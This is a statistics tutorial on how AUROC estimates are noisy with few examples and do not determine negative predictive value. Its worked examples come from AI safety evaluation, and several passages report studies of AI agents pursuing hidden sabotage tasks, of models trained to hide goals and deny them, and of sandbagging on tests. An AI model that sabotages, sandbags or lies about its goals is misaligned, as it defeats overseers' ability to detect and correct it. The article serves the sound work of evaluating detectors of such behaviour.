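# Limitations of AUROC for evaluating detectors: sampling noise and missing negative predictive value

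## How AUROC is computed, and the terms used with it

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a detector separates examples with some behaviour from examples without it. Here, a detector is any system that gives each example a score, where a higher score means the behaviour is more likely to be present. An AUROC of 1 means that every example with the behaviour scored higher than every example without it, while guessing gives about 0.5. In AI safety work, the detector may be a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags deceptive answers) or a filter that flags jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get a model past its safety rules. Doctors use the same measure for diagnostic tests, and much of the statistical work on it comes from medicine.

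### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

Suppose a probe has scored nine answers from a language model, and the evaluator knows which ones are deceptive. The four deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. These are the positive examples, where "positive" means only that the behaviour is present. The five honest answers are the negative examples, and they score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The probe separates the two groups fairly well, but one honest answer scores 0.7, higher than two of the deceptive ones, and one deceptive answer scores only 0.3.

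A detector flags an example when its score is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, the probe flags six of the nine answers. Comparing these results with the true labels gives four counts, which form a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Deceptive (positive) | Honest (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 true positives (TP) | 3 false positives (FP) | 6 |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative (FN) | 2 true negatives (TN) | 3 |
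| Total | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Nearly every measure of a detector at a single threshold is a ratio of these counts. Four measures matter most, and the key detail of each is its denominator.

| Measure | Formula | Divides by | At threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also recall or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | all positive examples | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate (FPR), or one minus specificity | FP / (FP + TN) | all negative examples | 3/5 = 0.60 |
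| Positive predictive value (PPV), also precision | TP / (TP + FP) | all flagged examples | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | all unflagged examples | 2/3 = 0.67 |

TPR and FPR have the true class totals (the columns of the confusion matrix) as denominators, while PPV and NPV have the verdict totals (the rows). They are easy to confuse because the same counts appear in the numerators. Dividing the three true positives by the four deceptive answers gives a TPR of 0.75, but dividing them by the six flagged answers gives a PPV of only 0.50. The one deceptive answer that the probe missed is a quarter of the deceptive answers (the miss rate, which is one minus TPR) but a third of the answers that the probe passed as clean.

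Which pair of measures is useful depends on what a person already knows. An evaluator with a labelled test set knows the truth and wants to learn how the detector responds to it, so she uses the measures computed from the columns. Someone who relies on the detector in practice knows only its verdict and needs the measures computed from the rows to judge whether to believe it.

Moving between the two requires one more quantity, the base rate or prevalence: the share of positives among the examples that the detector meets in use. In the test set above, positives make up 4/9 of the examples, but that figure only reflects how the evaluator put the set together. A deployed probe might meet one deceptive answer in a thousand. TPR and FPR need not change on that account, since each looks inside one true class and ignores how large the other is. PPV and NPV each combine examples from both classes,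 so the base rate enters directly. Writing b for the base rate, a fraction b × TPR of all examples are positives that the detector flags, and a fraction (1 − b) × FPR are negatives that it flags. PPV is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, and the same reasoning applied to the unflagged examples gives NPV:

PPV = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

NPV = (1 − b) × (1 − FPR) / [(1 − b) × (1 − FPR) + b × (1 − TPR)]

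With b = 4/9, these formulas give the 0.50 and 0.67 in the table. A different base rate generally gives different values, even with the same detector and threshold. The PPV and NPV measured on a test set therefore apply in deployment only if the share of positives there is about the same as in the test set.

### From the threshold to the curve

The choice of 0.35 was arbitrary. Each threshold gives a TPR and an FPR, and this pair is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point, with TPR on the vertical axis and FPR on the horizontal. To draw it, the evaluator starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it past one score at a time, plotting each point.

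| Threshold | Answer that the probe newly flags | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.9, deceptive | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.8, deceptive | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.7, honest | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.6, deceptive | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.5, honest | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.4, honest | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.3, deceptive | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.2, honest | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1, honest | 1 | 1 |

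The result is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each of the four deceptive answers moves it up by a quarter, and each of the five honest answers moves it right by a fifth. A perfect detector's curve would rise straight to the top before moving right. If a detector's scores were unrelated to whether an answer is deceptive, its curve would stay close to the diagonal, given enough examples.

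AUROC is the area under this staircase. Each of the five steps to the right has a strip under it, 0.2 wide and as tall as the TPR at that point. The heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the area is 4 × 0.2 = 0.80. AUROC is therefore also the average TPR across all false positive rates from 0 to 1, with every part of that range weighted equally.

### The same number from counting pairs

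We can also get 0.80 without the curve, by pairing every deceptive answer with every honest one and counting the pairs in which the deceptive answer has the higher score. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five honest answers. The one at 0.6 scores higher than four, all but the honest answer at 0.7, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 0.80.

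The two methods give the same result because each strip under the curve corresponds to one honest answer, and the strip's height is the share of deceptive answers that scored higher than that honest answer. Averaging the heights over all honest answers gives the share of deceptive-honest pairs in which the deceptive answer scored higher. This is why AUROC is usually defined as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half.

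Hanley and McNeil (1982) made this interpretation familiar in medicine with *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They wrote for radiologists and complained that the field's literature lacked an intuitive explanation of the area. They took the equality from earlier work by Green and Swets on experiments in which an observer sees two stimuli and must say which contains the signal. They also stressed that the pair count is the Wilcoxon (or Mann-Whitney) statistic, which researchers had long used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The proof does not assume that the score distributions follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

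Their main example shows how ties are counted. A reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs, the diseased scan had the higher rating in 2,487, the ratings were equal in 310, and the normal scan had the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half a point gives 2,642 points out of 2,958, an area of 0.893. When Hanley and McNeil instead fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings, assuming two bell-shaped distributions, the area was 0.911. They attributed the difference to the coarse scale, which tends to make the area from counting pairs slightly lower than a finer scale would. The same caution seems to apply when the detector is a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5.

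AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the nine-answer example would not change any of the 20 comparisons or the AUROC. This makes it easier to compare detectors whose scores run on different scales. It also means that AUROC does not show whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of deception.

### Why evaluators like it

The most obvious attraction of AUROC is that evaluators can report it without choosing a threshold. Many studies use 0.5, as do Chicco and Jurman (2023) in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, though they acknowledge that this convention is arbitrary. In the nine-answer example, a threshold of 0.4 gives a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.4. Raising it to 0.5 halves the FPR without lowering the TPR, but raising it again to 0.6 lowers the TPR to 0.50 without reducing the FPR. Whoever deploys the detector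 still has to choose a threshold.

AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of positives to negatives in the test set, called the class mix. If the evaluator put ten copies of each honest answer into the set, there would be 200 pairs and 160 wins, which is 0.80 again. This matters because positives are often scarce and expensive to collect, and two research groups will rarely end up with the same proportions. However, AUROC can change if the added negatives are easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose the evaluator added ten trivially honest answers to the original set, and all of them scored 0.05. The deceptive answers would win all 40 of the new pairs, for a total of 56 out of 60, and AUROC would rise to 0.93 although the probe had not improved. AUROC figures can therefore be compared across test sets with different proportions, but not necessarily across test sets with different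 content.

If a detector's scores carry no information, its expected AUROC is 0.5 whatever the class mix, because either example in a positive-negative pair is equally likely to score higher. A detector that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is tied. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has no fixed chance level. A detector that never flags anything is 50% accurate on a balanced test set and 95% accurate on one in which 95% of the examples are negative. An AUROC below 0.5 usually means that the detector tends to score negatives above positives and that reversing the scores would help.

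These conveniences partly explain why the method is so widespread. Chicco and Jurman found about 612,000 articles on Google Scholar containing the phrase "ROC curve", against 101,000 for "F1 score", another common measure, which combines precision and recall. The curve probably grew out of radar research around and after the Second World War. Chicco and Jurman repeat the usual story that American radar operators used it in the 1940s to tell enemy targets from noise, but a blog post, Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), found no evidence of wartime use and traced the name to 1953 reports on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Lee Lusted proposed the curve for radiology in the early 1970s, and *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) examined the area as a performance measure for machine-learning algorithms.

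Hanczar and colleagues objected in 2010 that AUROC estimates are noisy and that those from small samples can be far from the true value. Chicco and Jurman object that AUROC leaves out positive and negative predictive value (PPV and NPV), so a reader who sees only the AUROC can't tell how far to trust a positive or negative result.

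## Why AUROC is unreliable when examples are few

The AUROC that an evaluator calculates is an estimate of the detector's true AUROC, the figure she would get from an unlimited supply of examples. With a small test set, the estimate can change a lot depending on which examples she happened to collect. In the nine-answer example, the deceptive answer that scored 0.3 ranks below three of the five honest answers. If she had collected a deceptive answer scoring 0.95 instead, the same probe would have ranked 19 of the 20 pairs correctly rather than 16, and its AUROC would have been 0.95 rather than 0.80.

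### Why the number of pairs is misleading

AUROC is an average over n1 × n0 pairs, where n1 is the number of positive examples and n0 the number of negative ones. The pairs share examples, so having many pairs is not the same as having a large sample. The nine answers here produce 20 pairs from only nine scores. The deceptive answer at 0.3 appears in five of those pairs, and its low score counts against the probe in all five.

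The 109 CT scans from the previous section gave 2,958 pairs and an area of 0.893. If the pairs were independent, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) would be √(0.893 × 0.107 / 2,958), or about 0.006. Because the pairs share scans, Hanley and McNeil calculated 0.032, more than five times as much. They also compared the study with one in which the reader sees separate pairs, each made of two new scans. That study would need about 100 pairs to reach a standard error of 0.03, so the 2,958 overlapping pairs carried about as much information as 100 separate ones. Reusing scans still reduces the number needed, from 200 to 109.

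### The standard error, and why the scarcer class limits it

Hanley and McNeil gave this formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0) }

A is the true AUROC, which evaluators replace with their estimate. Q1 is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score higher than one randomly chosen negative. Q2 is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores higher than two randomly chosen negatives. If the pairs were independent, the first term, A(1 − A), would be enough. The Q1 term accounts for pairs that share a negative, and the Q2 term accounts for pairs that share a positive.

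An evaluator can count Q1 and Q2 in her data. Before she has any data, she can approximate them from A alone:

Q1 = A / (2 − A)

Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

These expressions are exact when the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil also tried bell-shaped and gamma distributions and found that the standard error barely changed. The exponential version was slightly more cautious for areas of 0.80 or more.

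For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and a test set of 10 positives and 10 negatives, Q1 is 0.8182, Q2 is 0.8526 and A² is 0.81. The numerator is 0.09 + 9 × 0.0082 + 9 × 0.0426, or about 0.547. Dividing by the 100 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.074. The same calculation for other test sets gives the following.

| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error at AUROC 0.90 |
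|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.065 |

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, an estimated AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96, which is about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many positives and four times as many negatives.

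The last row should most concern AI safety evaluators, because deceptive answers are harder to collect than honest ones. Adding 990 negatives to the smallest test set lowers the standard error from 0.074 to 0.065, while adding just 10 positives lowers it to 0.056. Without more positives, even unlimited negatives would leave the standard error at 0.065, because ten positives are too few to estimate how positives in general score. The standard error depends mainly on the size of the scarcer class, so a test set of 1,010 examples may be little better than one of 20.

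The formula's standard error depends on which class is small. It is 0.065 with 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, but only 0.029 with 1,000 positives and 10 negatives. The difference comes from the exponential model, in which the positives' scores at an AUROC of 0.90 are nine times as spread out as the negatives', so a few positives represent their class less reliably than a few negatives do. If both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the standard error would be about 0.048 whichever class had the 10 examples. The 0.065 is therefore a rough figure, but in both models the size of the small class limits how far adding examples of the other class can reduce the standard error.

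### How well a useless detector can score

For a detector whose scores carry no information, the formula becomes simpler. Any order of the scores is equally likely, so the chance that one particular example out of three comes last is one third. Q1 and Q2 are therefore both 1/3, A is 0.5, and the variance (the square of the standard error) is:

Variance = (n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 × n1 × n0)

For a useless detector tested on 10 positives and 10 negatives, the variance of the AUROC is 21/1,200, which gives a standard error of 0.132. About one time in twenty, such a detector will reach an AUROC of 0.72 or more. That threshold falls to about 0.60 with 50 of each and about 0.55 with 200 of each. Some published probes have AUROCs in the 0.70s, and a reader who doesn't know the size of the smaller class can't tell whether such a result is distinguishable from chance.

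Hanczar and colleagues proved that when the classes are indistinguishable, the variance of the AUROC estimate is always greater than 1/(3n), where n is the total number of examples. This follows from the formula above. For a fixed n, the variance is smallest when the classes are equal in size, because that maximizes n1 × n0. The variance is then (n + 1)/(3n²), slightly more than 1/(3n). An evaluator who wants a standard error below 0.05 for a useless detector therefore needs more than 133 examples, however they are divided between the classes.

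### Noise from training and noise from testing

Hanczar and colleagues studied a harder problem than testing a finished detector. Biomedical researchers often have to train a classifier and estimate its performance using the same few dozen patients. Hanczar's team simulated this with data from known statistical models and with real microarray data (measurements of the activity of many genes at once). They trained three kinds of classifier: linear discriminant analysis and two support vector machines. They estimated each classifier's AUROC with five methods, including three forms of cross-validation, and compared the estimates with the true values.

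With small samples, estimated AUROC typically differed considerably from true AUROC. The two were also weakly correlated, even with large samples, so a classifier with a higher estimate was not reliably a better one. The weak correlation may matter less with large samples, because classifiers trained on different large samples from the same source tend to have nearly the same true AUROC. When true AUROC varies so little, the estimates can all be close to it and still correlate weakly with it. The gap between estimated and true AUROC is therefore better evidence that small samples are a problem.

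The researchers also used resampling to check some published ROC results, and found them unreliable.

These findings don't transfer directly to a fixed probe that someone else trained. For a fixed probe, only the small test sample adds noise to the measured AUROC, and the Hanley–McNeil standard error applies. Evaluating a method of training probes adds a second source of noise, because a different small training sample would have produced a different probe with a different true AUROC. The Hanley–McNeil formula leaves out this variation.

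In one experiment in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training data improved probes that detect sabotage by AI agents. For each data size below the full set, they drew ten random training samples and averaged the results. Their error bars combine the variation between those draws with the variation from resampling the test episodes.

### Confidence intervals

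The two usual ways to calculate an interval for AUROC are DeLong's method, from 1988, and the bootstrap. DeLong's method gives each example its own score. For a positive, this is the share of negatives that it outscores, and for a negative it is the share of positives that outscore it. In the nine-answer example, the four deceptive answers get 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and the five honest ones get 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.80, the AUROC. The squared standard error is the variance of the first list divided by n1, plus the variance of the second list divided by n0:

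0.08 / 4 + 0.04375 / 5 = 0.02875

The standard error is therefore 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 1.13, which is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1. An evaluator would normally cut the interval off at 1, but a value above 1 is a sign that a symmetric interval fits badly when the sample is small or the AUROC is close to 1.

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in an AUROC by resampling instead of using a formula. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from her examples, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. She calculates the AUROC, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. She usually draws positives and negatives separately to keep the class sizes fixed. *pROC* (2011), which describes a software package for ROC analysis,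 recommends 10,000 repetitions for a fair estimate of the second significant digit, since the package's default of 2,000 is good only for the first. In its comparison tests, DeLong's method and the bootstrap gave closely matching results. DeLong's method is faster, but the bootstrap also works for quantities it can't handle, such as the area under only part of the curve.

Both methods fail when the observed AUROC is exactly 1. Every positive outscores every negative, so every entry in DeLong's two lists is 1 and both variances are zero. Resampling keeps the positives and negatives perfectly separated, so every bootstrap repetition also gives 1. Both methods therefore produce an interval from 1 to 1, which a reader might take as certainty even if the test set had only five positives.

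As a rule of thumb, Hanley and McNeil recommended switching to an exact binomial interval, the kind used for a count of successes in independent trials, when fewer than five misordered pairs are expected among the equivalent number of independent pairs. That equivalent number can't be calculated from their formula when the observed AUROC is 1, but m, the size of the smaller class, is a safe substitute. Matching each example in the smaller class with a different example in the larger one gives m pairs that share no examples. If the true AUROC is A, the chance that all m pairs are in the right order is A^m. Any A for which this chance is below 2.5% is too low to be plausible, so the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/m).

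| Examples in the smaller class | Lower end of the 95% interval when AUROC is 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

This bound is conservative because it ignores all the other pairs. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* covers several alternatives, including AUROC versions of the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson binomial intervals. Another common fix is to calculate the interval for the log odds, log(A / (1 − A)), and convert back. This keeps the upper end below 1 but doesn't help with a perfect score, whose log odds are infinite.

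### Comparing two detectors on the same examples

Most papers report AUROC to show that one detector is better than another. Showing this takes a lot of data if each detector has its own test set. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 0.85 against 0.90, it needs about 350 of each.

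Evaluators usually run both detectors on the same examples, and this helps. If the test set happens to contain several unusually blatant lies, both detectors will score well, and much of that luck cancels when we subtract one AUROC from the other. With r as the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose both standard errors are 0.032 and the gap between the detectors is 0.05. If we treat the estimates as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the correlation r between the estimates is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.020, and the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provided a table for estimating r from the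 correlations between the paired ratings. Today it is easier to bootstrap the difference by repeatedly drawing a resample, scoring both detectors on it, and recording the gap.

The correlation between two ROC curves can matter more than the size of the difference between them. In a medical example, *pROC* compares an original ROC curve with smoothed versions of it. A difference of 1.5 percentage points was far stronger evidence (p = 0.0000006) than one of 5.1 points (p = 0.0006), because the curves in the first pair were more closely correlated. Two detectors' separate intervals can overlap heavily even when the detectors differ reliably on the examples they share, because separate intervals don't account for this correlation.

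### An audit with five correct answers

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026), a recent audit of hallucination detectors, shows several of these problems together. Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on two language models small enough to run on a phone. One detector uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The other three compare the model's answer with five more answers to the same question. Of these, the lexical baseline counts shared wording, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use a second model to check whether the answers agree in meaning. Each language model answered 200 trivia questions without looking anything up.

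Llama-3.2-3B answered only 12 questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-3B answered only five. Hallucinations are the positive class here, so the negatives are scarce, whereas usually the positives are.

| Detector | Llama: AUROC (95% interval) | Qwen: AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
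| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

The intervals are 0.13 to 0.36 wide, which Mittal and Mittal attribute to the small number of correct answers. Qwen has the narrowest interval despite having only five correct answers. One reason is that AUROC varies less when it is close to 1. The other is that the bootstrap only resamples those five answers, so it misses the scores that other correct answers might have had. With five examples, it underestimates the variation in that class by about a tenth on average. For the token-margin detector on Qwen, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval between 0.19 and 0.38 wide, depending on which class has the more spread-out scores, so the published width of 0.13 is probably too small.

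The paper's main finding is that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two random rankings would be at least this inverted one time in six. On Qwen, the four detectors score within 0.036 of each other, so their order may well be luck. The results do support the more modest advice that developers should test detectors on their own model instead of relying on a ranking from another.

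Mittal and Mittal also call the low-compute lexical baseline "statistically indistinguishable" from the two meaning-based detectors because the intervals overlap. All the detectors scored the same questions, so a paired comparison would have been the right test. It might have found a difference, particularly on Llama, where the baseline leads by 0.11 or more.

Confidence intervals for sampling noise don't reveal labelling errors, as Mittal and Mittal's second dataset shows. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, an automatic labeller marked about 60% of the answers as correct. With the classes nearly balanced, the intervals narrowed to widths of 0.15 to 0.17, even though the AUROCs were close to 0.5, where sampling noise is greatest. But Mittal and Mittal concluded that the labeller had marked about half of the wrong answers as correct, which made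 the labels too poor for the AUROCs to mean much.

### Related examples and whole models

All of the formulas so far assume that the examples are independent of each other, but test sets for AI systems often break this assumption. An evaluator may write 20 scenarios and generate ten transcripts from each, for a total of 200. Transcripts from one scenario share a setting, a prompt and often a way of lying, so a probe that finds one easy will probably find the others easy too. A standard approximation for the number of independent examples that would carry the same information is:

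Effective sample size = n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of examples, k is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two examples in the same group. With n = 200, k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200/5.5, or about 36. If half of those 36 are positives and the true AUROC is 0.90, the standard error is about 0.054, whereas the usual formula with 100 positives and 100 negatives would give 0.023. The approximation is designed for simple averages and is only a rough guide for AUROC, but it suggests that generating another ten transcripts per scenario would help little. Even with unlimited transcripts from the same scenarios, the effective sample size would never exceed 40.

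A better approach is to bootstrap the groups, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their sabotage probes. Their main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task and may also have instructions to pursue a hidden one. The probe scores every step the agent takes, and the positives are the steps after the sabotage begins. Steps from one run of the agent (an episode) are closely related, so the researchers drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of whole episodes. Treating every step as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

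The 700 episodes come from only 14 scenarios, about 50 per scenario. Resampling episodes shows how much the AUROC might change with new episodes from the same scenarios, but a developer will want to know how the probe performs in scenarios outside the benchmark. Even if the correlation between episodes in the same scenario were only 0.1, 700 episodes in groups of 50 would carry about as much information as 119 independent ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions, and this difference of 0.010 might disappear with different scenarios.

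The problem is most severe when each example is a whole model. An auditor might want to test a method for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it could on a test. She can score each model precisely by collecting thousands of its answers, but the sample size is the number of models when she measures how well the method tells sandbagging models from honest ones. With three sandbagging models and three honest ones, a useless method will separate them perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, one time in 20. With five of each, this falls to one time in 252, but the estimated AUROC of a method whose true AUROC is 0.90 still has a standard error of about 0.11.

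Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, to see whether the probes could tell false denials from honest ones. They reported each model separately, which was a good decision because the results varied so much. Five of the AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997, two were 0.81 and 0.83, and the last, for a model trained to sandbag on maths, was 0.63. They argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal, and its AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but someone deploying the probe on a ninth model would have only eight models' results from which to estimate how well it will work, no matter how many denials were tested per model.

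### Pooling scores from cross-validation

When labelled examples are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of setting some aside for testing. They split the data into parts, or folds, train a detector on all but one, score the one left out, and repeat until every example has a score. Many then pool the scores and calculate a single AUROC, which can be badly wrong because the scores come from different detectors whose scales may not match.

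Suppose a researcher has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and she leaves out one example at a time, training on the other 19 and scoring the one left out. Her detector ignores its input and outputs the share of positives in its training data. When she leaves out a positive, 9 of the remaining 19 examples are positive, so that positive scores 0.47. When she leaves out a negative, 10 of the 19 are positive, so that negative scores 0.53. Every negative therefore scores higher than every positive, and the pooled AUROC is 0, although a detector that ignores its input should get 0.5.

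Real classifiers show a weaker version of the same effect, because most of them learn how common each class is. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) reports simulations in which pooled tenfold cross-validation could give AUROCs below 0.3 on random data. Balancing the classes across folds reduces the problem but may not remove it. With 30 examples and ten folds, each fold has three examples, so it can't contain equal numbers of both classes. The researchers found that even this small imbalance could cause substantial bias. The effect is strongest when the real signal is weak.

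The bias can also go the other way. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) describes another detector that ignores its input. Its score is one divided by the number of positives in its training data, minus one divided by the number of negatives. Leaving out a positive raises this score and leaving out a negative lowers it, so the pooled AUROC is 1.

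Parker and colleagues recommended calculating AUROC separately for each fold and averaging the results. This removes the pooling bias, but each fold's AUROC then depends on very few examples, and a fold without any positives has no AUROC. In *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009), Airola and colleagues argued for leaving out one positive and one negative at a time. The researcher trains a detector on all the other examples, checks whether it scores the positive higher than the negative, and repeats this for every pair. Each comparison therefore uses scores from the same detector. In a later simulation study, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, this method was almost unbiased and varied no more than the best alternatives.

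Montoya Perez and colleagues tested the method on samples of 30 examples, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. Leaving out one example at a time gave AUROCs that were clearly too low in most settings, while leaving out pairs gave AUROCs close to the true values. All of the methods were noisiest when only three of the 30 examples were positive. Leaving out pairs requires training a new detector for every pair of one positive and one negative, or 2,500 times with 50 of each. That is manageable for a linear probe but not for a fine-tuned language model.

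### Picking the best layer or seed

A researcher can train a probe on each of a language model's dozens of layers, and can also vary the random seed, the training settings and the wording of the prompt. If she tries all these options on the test set and reports the highest AUROC, she is partly selecting for luck.

Suppose 20 detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and their estimates vary independently. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, each estimate has a standard error of 0.032. The highest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so if only the best result is reported, it will average about 0.96. If all 20 detectors are useless, with a true AUROC of 0.50, the best estimate will average about 0.61. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the estimates for the 0.90 detectors have a correlation of 0.8,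 the average overestimate falls from 0.06 to about 0.027, which is still larger than many improvements reported in papers.

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) found signs of this kind of inflation in published work. Among studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, smaller studies reported higher accuracy, although real performance should not improve with less data. In the paper's simulations, ordinary cross-validation gave biased results even with 1,000 examples, while a separate test set or nested cross-validation gave unbiased results at every sample size. Nested cross-validation makes all modeling choices inside the training data and uses the outer folds only for the final score.

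Another solution is to average several detectors instead of picking the best one. For their simpler probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one per layer and averaged those whose error on the training data was low enough, so they never had to choose a layer by its test result. They still had to choose how to question the agent. They tried three versions of a follow-up such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and used a more specific version on their second benchmark because long episodes there caused false positives. They seem to have made that choice after seeing some results. On the larger Qwen models, the wording changed a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.06, several times the 0.010 gap between the best probe and the best monitor.

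### Whether other measures are any steadier

Every measure is noisy when examples are few, and AUROC is often one of the steadier ones because it uses the order of all the scores. TPR at a single threshold uses only whether each positive scores above it. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a TPR of about 0.70 at an FPR of 10%. With 10 positives, the standard error of that TPR is about 0.145, roughly twice the 0.074 for AUROC. The TPR figure leaves out the noise added by setting the threshold from a small sample of negatives. In *pROC*'s medical example of 141 patients, the interval for TPR at an FPR of 10% ran from 33% to 69%.

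AUROC has only a small advantage over accuracy when examples are few. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the same detector's AUROC is 3.0 standard errors above guessing, while its accuracy at the best threshold, about 0.82, is 2.8 standard errors above. Accuracy can also be given as a count, such as "16 out of 20", which shows how small the sample is, whereas an AUROC of 0.90 could come from 20 examples or 20,000.

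Noise is a poor reason to replace AUROC with a rate at one threshold, because that rate will usually be noisier. An AUROC should be published with its interval, the number of examples in each class, and the number of separate scenarios or models those examples come from, so that readers can judge how noisy it is.

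## Why AUROC does not determine negative predictive value

More examples reduce sampling noise, and with unlimited examples an evaluator would know her detector's AUROC exactly. She still couldn't calculate negative predictive value (NPV) from it, and people need the NPV to decide whether to believe a detector that has found nothing.

### Three inputs and two losses

NPV depends on TPR, FPR and the base rate b. Powers (2020) notes in *Evaluation* that these three determine every other ratio in the confusion matrix. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that adding the total number of examples gives the counts themselves. Suppose a probe with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 is run on 1,000 answers, of which 10% are deceptive. It flags 80 of the 100 deceptive answers and 45 of the 900 honest ones. That leaves 20 deceptive and 855 honest answers unflagged, so NPV is 855/875,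 or 0.977.

NPV depends on the TPR, the FPR and the base rate, and AUROC gives none of them. The ROC curve itself omits the base rate, because each point records only a TPR and an FPR. Chicco and Jurman describe two confusion matrices that share one point on the curve, with an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.6. Two thirds of the examples are positive in the first matrix and one third in the second, so NPV is 0.53 in the first and 0.82 in the second.

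Reducing the ROC curve to its area discards the operating point. The area is an average TPR, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes, and an average doesn't determine the value at any one point. An evaluator can calculate NPV at every point from the whole curve and a base rate, but generally can't calculate it at any point from only the area and a base rate.

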